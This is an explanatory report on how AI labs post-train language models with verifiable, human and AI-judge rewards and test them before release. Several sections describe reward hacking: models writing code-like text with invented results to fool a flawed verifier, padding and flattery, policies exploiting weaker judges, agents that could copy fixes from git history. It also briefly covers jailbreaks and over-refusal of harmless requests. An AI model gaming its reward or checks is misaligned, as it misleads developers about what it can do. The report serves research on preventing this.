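# How frontier AI labs combine human, AI and verifiable feedback in post-training, and test models before release

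## Post-training, its three sources of reward, and the release decision

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do much of this work by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from a program that checks the result, from human preferences or from another AI model. When training ends, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and then releases it, restricts it or holds it back.

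### What a pretrained model lacks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates text by repeatedly picking one using those probabilities. It learns these probabilities in pretraining from web pages, books and code. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

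A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page on American politics might. Tülu 3 405B, the same model after post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

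*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traced the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making models larger did not solve this by itself. The smallest version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's post-trained model, had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

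Researchers have disagreed about whether post-training adds ability or mostly changes how a model responds. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argued that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. A change of format can't easily explain that gain, but the result doesn't show how much of the ability was already latent. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, points to signs that such training became viable only with the leading models of about 2024 onwards, so pretraining probably has to supply something to build on.

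### Demonstrations, then trial and error

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains to predict example answers token by token, much as it earlier predicted web pages. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. People write some of the example answers, but other models now write most of them. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA collected 3.7 million mathematics solutions from DeepSeek's models alone.

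Imitation has a limit. The model sees what a good answer looks like and gets no information about how its own answers fare, and reinforcement learning supplies that. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, which may be a short letter or a long session of editing files and running commands. Training then repeats a loop:

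- **Generate.** The policy produces several rollouts for each prompt. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, so 512 attempts.
- **Score.** Each rollout receives a number, the reward.
- **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the better rollouts become more probable and the worse ones less so, by a formula that compares attempts at the same question.

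DeepSeek's first experimental model, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 such steps with no worked solutions to copy. If every attempt at a question fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the loop works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally.

A policy that can change without limit tends to find text that scores well and reads badly, because no reward captures exactly what its designers want. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

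$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here *r(x, y)* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over answers the current policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. With β at 0.1, making an answer ten times as probable as under the reference reduces the reward by about 0.23. Developers differ in how close they keep the policy to the reference. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its model could change a lot in short stages.

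### A test, a reader and a checklist

In Lambert's example of a *verifiable reward*, the policy has to write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. A program runs the code and compares three outputs with known values: 0 for the zeroth number, 1 for the first and 55 for the tenth. The reward is 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. The check gives the same result every time, and confident prose has no effect on it. But it can also pass poor solutions. The sample solution passes even though it calls itself twice at each stage and would need tens of billions of calls to compute the fiftieth number. A function that merely stored the three expected values would pass too.

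Building an environment to run a test in is harder than running the test. The phone maker Xiaomi, in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), describes training on more than 100,000 coding tasks, each of which needed a working copy of a software project. Xiaomi's automated set-up succeeded 70% of the time, and its cluster ran over 10,000 of these environments at once.

A reader can tell whether a letter of complaint to a landlord is firm without being rude, but no test suite or formula can, so developers ask people to compare answers. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators chose between answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred their choice, from "marginally" to "significantly" better. A second network, the *reward model*, trains on such choices until it can predict them. Its score then stands in for the annotators, who could never read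 every rollout.

This method can improve tone, clarity and tact, but it requires paid labelers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test and collected rankings on 33,000 prompts. The signal is also noisy, since their labelers agreed only about 73% of the time and a reward model can hardly be more consistent than the people it learns from. The labeler, who is not the tenant, may also not know whether the housing law cited in the letter is real. Lambert lists padding and flattery among the habits that models develop when they are trained too hard on such a score. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

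When a parent types "My baby has a fever," few annotators could judge the reply, and physicians' time is expensive. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write a *rubric* for each prompt, a list of 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer and labelled from "Essential" to "Pitfall". A judge model scores the reply on these criteria, and the scores become the reward. This method, a form of *AI feedback*, extends reinforcement learning to fields where no program can check the answer. It also lets developers see which criteria a reply met, but it requires running the judge model for every rollout.

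The fever prompt comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of what such checklists miss. Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its score for covering a health benchmark's criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its reply to the worried parent ran to nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which asks that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text. Points from easy criteria had made up for the missed decision. In creative and other writing, two judge models almost always preferred the trained version. All these scores came from models rather than clinicians. The judge's reading is also a weak point. In the medical tasks of *MetaRubric* (2026), judges kept crediting a criterion after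 the researchers had deleted the information it required.

In practice the categories overlap. Xiaomi pairs its checking programs with a judge model even for tasks with known answers. DeepSeek used its own model, rather than people, to choose the better answer in the 66,000 pairs that trained R1's helpfulness reward. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with a *generative reward model*, which reasons in writing before it scores. This model applies rubrics to tasks that are hard to check and needs only a small set of human judgements.

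### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, InstructGPT established the classic post-training sequence, in which a lab trains a model on demonstrations, trains a reward model, and then runs reinforcement learning against that reward model. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 model 85% of the time.

By July 2024 Meta had dropped the reinforcement-learning loop for Llama 3 but kept the reward model. In each of six rounds, the current model generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the current model on the chosen answers. Meta then trained it directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a simpler method called direct preference optimization. Meta's engineers had tried the older reinforcement-learning algorithm and found it needed more computing power and performed worse.

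*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) added a final stage that rewarded only answers that passed a check, and named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The results for its largest model show why the order of stages matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 63.4 after fine-tuning, 59.9 after preference training and 67.3 after the new stage.

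In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made rewards from checked answers central to post-training. The earlier R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations and reasoned well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. To train R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand conversational examples, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again on selected outputs, and finished with a stage that combined rewards from checked answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

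Lambert and Timbers (2026) observe in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that training one model on mathematics, coding and agent work in a single run eventually leads to trade-offs between them. NVIDIA adds that each domain gets fewer examples per batch as the number of domains grows. Xiaomi addressed this by training a separate specialist for each domain and then merging them by distillation, in which one student model learns to match the specialists on its own outputs. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scaled this method to more than ten specialists each. The approach is common in 2026 but not universal. Lambert and Timbers count GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 among the models that were trained in other ways, and in October NVIDIA used the merging stage for only one of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

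### From a trained model to a released one

The same training has to teach a model when to *refuse*, or withhold help, for instance when asked how to make a nerve agent. NVIDIA put about 135,000 safety examples in seven languages into Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning data and also included safety tasks in its reinforcement learning. Too much of this training makes a model refuse harmless questions such as "how to kill a linux process", which asks how to stop a program.

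A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model help with something it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. *Red-teaming* is the deliberate search for such failures before release, by people or other models. A *release gate* is a decision point that a model passes only if its test results and safeguards meet a stated standard. Each developer sets its own thresholds. The developer reports the tests, the safeguards and the decision in a *system card*.

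Put together, the path usually runs as follows, though developers reorder and repeat the steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, refusals included, gives it the form of an assistant.
3. Reinforcement learning improves it with tests, preferences and rubrics, in many 2026 recipes as a set of specialists.
4. Distillation merges the specialists, where there are any, into one model.
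5. The developer trains the model against known attacks, often during steps 2 to 4, and adds outside safeguards such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs.
6. Staff, outside experts and automated systems test the result and red-team it.
7. At the release gate the developer releases the model, restricts who may use it or for what, or delays it for more work.
8. A system card goes out with the release, and the developer watches for misuse and failures in use.

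Public knowledge of the first half comes mainly from developers such as DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi, whose model weights anyone can download. Their technical reports describe rewards and algorithms in detail, including the number of rollouts. Of 26 reasoning-model reports from 2025 that Lambert lists, 24 came with open weights, but only 10 came with all or most of the training data. Closed labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not release the weights of their leading models or most details of their rewards, but they publish long accounts of steps 6 and 7. An outsider can therefore study how DeepSeek scores an essay and how Anthropic tests for weapons knowledge, but can seldom study both the training and the testing of the same model.

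## Rewards that a program can check

A *verifier* is a program, like the one that checked the Fibonacci function, that computes a verifiable reward. One training run may need many verifiers. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA routed each rollout to the verifier or reward model for its kind of task.

### What the programs inspect

In mathematics, the verifier needs problems with known final answers. The prompt typically tells the model to put its answer in a marked box, and the program compares that answer with the reference. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The comparison is easy when every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, as in the AIME competition, and harder when the answer is a formula. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a reference answer written as (6 − e²)/(6e²). A program that compares text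 would reject the equivalent answer 1/e² − 1/6. Some developers use software that recognises equivalent expressions. NVIDIA had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge the mathematics and science answers of Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning specialist. Both methods reward only the final answer, so a correct guess earns as much as a sound derivation.

For a programming task, the verifier runs the model's code against tests that the model can't see. Nemotron 3.5 Super trained on 2,847 problems from past Olympiad-level contests. The reward was 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise, so a nearly correct program scored the same as one that didn't compile. Other developers give partial credit by setting the reward to the share of tests passed. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) points out that, under either scheme, a test can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

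Format checks are even easier to set up because they need no reference answer. A program can tell whether a reply is valid JSON (a common format for structured data) or whether the model closed its reasoning section properly. When Nemotron 3.5 Super's video specialist got the reasoning section wrong, NVIDIA set the reward for the whole reply to zero and added a heavy penalty, so that a correct answer couldn't make up for the broken structure. Correct replies also lost up to 5% of their reward if the reasoning ran past 1,024 tokens. A valid file may still contain invented figures, so developers usually combine a format check with a check on the answer.

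An agent also leaves a log of the tools it called and the arguments it passed. A verifier can search that log for malformed, repeated or forbidden calls. NVIDIA penalised malformed and repeated calls in its vision specialist. Searching the log doesn't establish whether the agent did the work well, because an agent that did nothing would pass a check for forbidden calls. In some of its agent training, NVIDIA scored single steps instead of whole tasks by comparing the model's next action with an expert's at the same point.

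### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little by itself. One more success on a problem that the model nearly always solves is hardly informative, while a single success after fifteen failures is exactly what training should reinforce. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, handles this by comparing each rollout with other rollouts for the same prompt. If rollout *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its *advantage* is

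$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The sign of the advantage decides whether the rollout becomes more or less probable, and its size decides by how much.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a coding task and 4 of them pass. The mean reward is 4/16, or 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, which is about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The 4 positive advantages and the 12 negative ones add up to zero. Other pass counts give quite different weights:

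| Attempts that pass, of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none fail |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, though the developer has still paid for 16 attempts. Some researchers, including Bottman and Oblomkov, leave out the division by σ. The 4 passes in the example would then get +0.75 and the 12 failures −0.25, and a lone success would no longer count for so much more than a common one.

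The basic form of the method gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent spends forty steps on a dead end and then fixes the bug, training reinforces the dead end too. Over many rollouts this partly averages out, because useless steps also appear in attempts that fail.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Since a group of attempts with identical rewards provides no training signal, developers measure how often the model solves each task before they train on it. If the model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, all 16 attempts in a group fail 44% of the time, compared with 1% of the time if it has a 25% chance.

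To train the competitive-coding specialist described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA ran the starting model eight times on each problem and discarded the problems it solved every time. Only about 3,500 remained, and training on them raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of contest programming, from 90.0 to 92.4.

The right tasks depend on the model and change as it improves. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's agent training, NVIDIA measured task difficulty using the exact checkpoint from which training would start. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's terminal specialist, which works through a command line, it measured difficulty again whenever accuracy stopped rising. It is harder to decide whether to keep tasks that the model never solves, because they waste computing power now but may become useful later in the run.

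### Training a coding agent without giving away the answer

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's software-engineering specialist in three stages. It fine-tuned the base model on agent data, then trained it on single steps, and finally on whole tasks. In the last stage, the model works in a copy of a software project for up to 200 turns, reading files and running commands, and produces a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The verifier runs hidden tests on the patch and returns a binary reward, which GRPO uses to update the model.

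A single pass or fail is a crude way to judge 200 turns of work, and NVIDIA found that it sometimes rewarded or penalised the wrong behaviour. An attempt that reaches the turn limit or times out would normally score zero, and training would then discourage every step in it, including the good ones. NVIDIA masks the loss on such attempts so that they don't affect the update, but this means the model gets no direct penalty for running out of turns or time. An attempt can also pass despite containing a malformed tool call, and training would then encourage the bad call along with the rest. To prevent this, NVIDIA gives a negative advantage to only the tokens in that call.

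The agent could also cheat by looking up the reference solution. Software projects normally record every change in a version-control system called git, and when a task comes from a bug that someone has already fixed, the later part of that record contains the fix. NVIDIA rewrites the project's history to look like a fresh copy from just before the fix. It deletes the later changes because low-level git commands can recover hidden ones. A filter then blocks downloads from GitHub's web pages and file servers, and commands that would fetch the history back over the network. Without these measures, looking up the fix would earn the same reward as working it out, and GRPO would reinforce whichever the model managed more often.

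The specialist scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real GitHub issues. NVIDIA's general model scored 65.8% after its own reinforcement learning. The two models also had different fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden tests.

### Paying a model to admit that it does not know

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a model should always guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. A common remedy, which *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes, pays +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability *q* of being right, answering pays better than abstaining when

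$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The developer chooses how cautious the model should be by choosing the penalty, but each penalty gives only one level of caution.

Some methods vary the reward for abstaining by question. In *TIAR* (2026), it ranges from −1, when all the model's attempts at a question succeed, to +1, when they all fail. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the model still does better to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%, but the difference in expected reward between answering and abstaining is twice what it would be with a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining.

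The size of the reward for abstaining can determine whether a model answers almost every question or none. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward on multiple-choice medical questions. Granite-3.3-2B, a small model, almost never abstained at −0.5 and abstained on every question at +0.3. At +0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on only 41% of questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same training didn't reduce wrong answers on open-ended questions, mainly because the model so rarely said "I don't know" to begin with. GRPO can't reinforce abstention if no rollout in a group abstains.

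Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when this kind of shift towards abstaining happens. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, adding the wrong-answer penalty *c* to every reward doesn't affect training. The rewards are then 1 + *c* for a right answer, *c* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. In their experiment on grade-school mathematics, a small Qwen model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining have the same average reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. At some settings where abstaining had the higher average reward, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems. The model abstained on many problems it could solve, although the formula above implies a separate decision for each question.

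The same arithmetic applies to any claim that is rewarded without being checked. In another of their experiments, the model says whether a Python function is correct. If it replies "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the function fail, and a program checks that input. The reply "correct" is rewarded unchecked. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability *p*, looking for one earns more on average only when *p* times the reward for a counterexample exceeds the guaranteed reward for "correct". Across seven conditions, including the mathematics one, no run above this threshold collapsed into taking the guaranteed reward. Some runs slightly below it also avoided this collapse, because the model got better at the harder option in time. Setting the reward for bug reports too high also caused errors. At three times the break-even level, two code models called about half of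 all correct programs buggy.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur regardless of what the model wrote, so it can't learn to trigger them. It can learn to trigger systematic errors, which depend on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

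Random errors mostly slow training down. If the verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, a right answer still earns 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ more than a wrong one on average. If both rates are 20%, the difference shrinks to 0.6 but stays positive. In experiments published in April 2026, Plesner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and inverted all the test results in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be nearly three points. The score dropped substantially when 40% or more of the groups were inverted.

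Real verifiers don't make errors at random, so training with real ones is the more useful test. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues did this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) for medical, legal and financial questions, where a judge model scores each reply against a rubric. They screened 52 models as judges, chose 12 to supply training rewards, and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive reference models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained models on held-out questions.

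Google's open model Gemma 4 26B was a good and very cheap judge. Policies trained with it finished on average 1 point, on a 100-point scale, behind those trained with the best judge in each setting, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading a thousand medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Opus 4.6. Choosing even cheaper judges reduced quality. When a rule picked the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, or the cheapest overall if none qualified, the resulting policies finished 2.7 points behind on average and 6.2 points behind on the mixed medical set.

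The paper's title overstates its results. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally well, each with an F1 score (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.76. Training with Gemma as judge produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than it was before training. Training with a weaker judge, LFM2 24B, also left the smallest policy well below its starting point. Plesner and colleagues identified the good cheap judges only after seeing the results, never trained a policy with one of the expensive reference judges, and ran no dedicated test of whether a policy could exploit a judge's biases. Their study shows that a cheap judge can be good enough, but developers can't tell from an agreement score alone whether a particular judge will be.

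Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested exploitable errors directly. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact verifier raises the success rate from about 20% to 90%, and then built faults into the verifier:

- **Rejecting right answers in a common format** only delayed training, because the model switched to another format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English had this effect. One model learned to answer in Chinese.
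- **Accepting answers that were merely close** made progress stall. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every rollout earned the reward and there was little left to learn from.
- **Accepting any reply that contained a certain word** had effects that depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model added the word, went on doing mostly correct arithmetic and levelled off early. With "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and its true success rate fell to nearly zero.

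The error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict any of this. When the researchers halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted by allowing errors in only one direction, there were fewer false positives at first, but the final model was worse. Using an exact verifier on every tenth step mostly repaired the stalled runs, while the collapsing runs needed it on every second step.

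These faults were artificial, and ordinary test suites may do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks twice, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about a hundred newer ones. The original tests rewarded 2,821 solutions that the newer tests rejected, and nearly half of those contained real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on held-out tasks.

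A likely reason is that these errors had little in common. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passes one task's three weak tests is useless on the next task. Zhang found the same wrong outputs in the untrained model, and they didn't become more frequent during training. A larger model in a longer run might still find a trick that works across tasks, and Zhang makes no claim beyond this scale. The tasks with weak tests were easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This count closely tracked where training later rewarded wrong code.

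## Human preferences and AI judges as rewards

When no program can check an answer, developers have to turn many judgements by people or models into numbers that a training algorithm can use.

### From comparisons to a score

Annotators usually compare answers instead of grading them. Two people who disagree about whether a letter deserves 6 or 7 out of 10 may still agree that it beats another letter. GRPO, however, needs a number for each answer. The classic way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

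$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the annotators' choices. If the annotator did choose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is nearly three times as large. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, describe this as the typical objective of early *scalar* reward models, which output a single number.

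The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. People would probably prefer an answer that scores 1.2 to one that scores 0.2, but both could be bad. GRPO can use such scores because it subtracts the group's mean from each one. The formula also allows for some disagreement between annotators. If 73 of 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than the other answer's, so the model learns a moderate preference instead of a certain one.

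But a single number leaves out the reasons for the choice, such as A being kinder and B more accurate. If annotators often choose longer answers because those answers are more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those its annotators compared, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike any of those answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens as this optimization increases. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimized policies against a second, "proxy" reward model. Both scores rose at first, but past some point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as *over-optimization*.

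For reinforcement learning, a short formula fits the gold score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it as

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The gain has disappeared by *d* = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at a divergence of 55.

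For this reason, the standard objective penalizes a policy for drifting from the reference model. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given distance from that model but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. It can still keep a policy from drifting too far. DeepSeek used a more direct way to limit optimization against preference rewards, applying them only for the last 400 steps of R1's training.

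*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the proxy comes from a finite number of comparisons, so the position of the peak must depend on that number. A developer should therefore consider the size of the preference dataset when choosing the permitted divergence.

Direct preference optimization, which Meta used for Llama 3, needs no separate reward model but has the same problem. The 2024 study used GPT-4's verdicts as its gold standard and found the same rise and fall in quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

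### From a constitution to a checklist

In 2022, Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does some of the annotators' work by applying written principles. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) describes two phases of training. In the first, the model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer against the principles and rewrites it, sometimes several times. The final versions become examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the second phase, the model writes pairs of answers, and another model judges which answer in each pair fits the principles better. These judgements can train a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for human choices. The approach made comparisons cheap and let outsiders read the standard behind them.

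Anthropic has used versions of the method on its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026 it released the current text, *Claude's Constitution*, for anyone to use without permission. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, according to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. Claude uses it to write material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and answers that fit its values. Claude also uses it to rank possible answers. These rankings are the closest to a reward because each one contains comparisons between pairs of answers (six for a ranking of four), but Anthropic's list doesn't specify how the company turns the rankings into a reward.

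Some of the constitution's influence may come through imitation instead. Anthropic has experimented with training a base model on documents that other models wrote, including fictional stories and descriptions of who Claude is, before fine-tuning it on a small set of chats. One motive was that the older approach, which had been enough for chatbots, wasn't enough for agents. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* acknowledges that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat data with human feedback and no tool use.

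A constitution covers every prompt, so the judge still has to work out what honesty or helpfulness requires of a particular letter. A rubric spells that out for one prompt. The judge gives each criterion a value *v*, the rubric gives it a weight *w*, and the score is the weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a tenant asks for a letter of under 150 words about heating that broke down on 3 November. The model writes a polite letter that gives the date of the breakdown and asks for a repair "as soon as possible". A judge that can answer yes (1), partly (0.5) or no (0) might score it like this:

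| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the repair by a specific date | 5 | partly | 2.5 |
| Is firm without insults or threats | 4 | yes | 4 |
| States the fault and when it began | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Offers times when a repairer can visit | 2 | no | 0 |
| Total | 14 | | 9.5 |

The score is 9.5 out of 14, or 0.68. Suppose a second letter sets a deadline, states the fault, offers times and calls the landlord a crook. It scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, and wins. As in the reply about the baby's fever, points from other criteria have made up for a serious flaw.

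One remedy is to make some criteria compulsory. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model whose rubrics separate "hard rules" from "principles". In one test case, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. One competing judge chose an answer about armed conflict, and another never reached a decision. The new model's rubric included a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, which ruled out the answer about armed conflict. A hard rule against insults would likewise rule out the second letter.

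Weighted averages also produce ties. Four yes-or-no criteria allow only 16 patterns of verdicts, and competent answers to the same prompt will often get the same one. A group of rollouts that all tie gives GRPO no training signal. Jiang and colleagues replace each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion the judge rates 95% likely to be true contributes 0.9, and one rated 60% likely contributes 0.2, whereas both would have counted equally as yes-or-no verdicts.

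In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) tested finer scoring by training a small model to rewrite search queries. With a reward of 0 or 1, only 6.5% of groups contained any difference in reward. Combining a rubric with a graded measure of the search results raised that share to 44%.

### Judges that reason, and a policy that judges itself

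Current generative reward models both learn from comparisons and apply written criteria. The one in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reads a conversation, two candidate answers and any principles that NVIDIA supplies. Without principles, it judges general helpfulness and quality. It writes out its reasoning, then scores each answer and ranks the pair. If there are several principles, it does this for each one before reaching an overall verdict, and only the overall scores serve as the policy's reward.

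NVIDIA trains this judge by reinforcement learning too, rewarding it for predicting the scores and rankings attached to pairs of answers. The judge learns from these comparisons what makes an answer better in general, and NVIDIA uses the principles to specify what matters in a given round. After each round of chat training, NVIDIA tested the policy for weaknesses and collected data aimed at them. It could then change the principles without retraining the judge. NVIDIA had also used a judge from the same Nemotron line earlier, to select chat examples for supervised fine-tuning. The open model GLM-5 wrote several answers to each prompt, and the judge picked the one to imitate.

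NVIDIA found that as its policies became more capable, they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable than the policy. Judges that reasoned before scoring were harder to exploit but still failed often. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra itself and trained it on more data.

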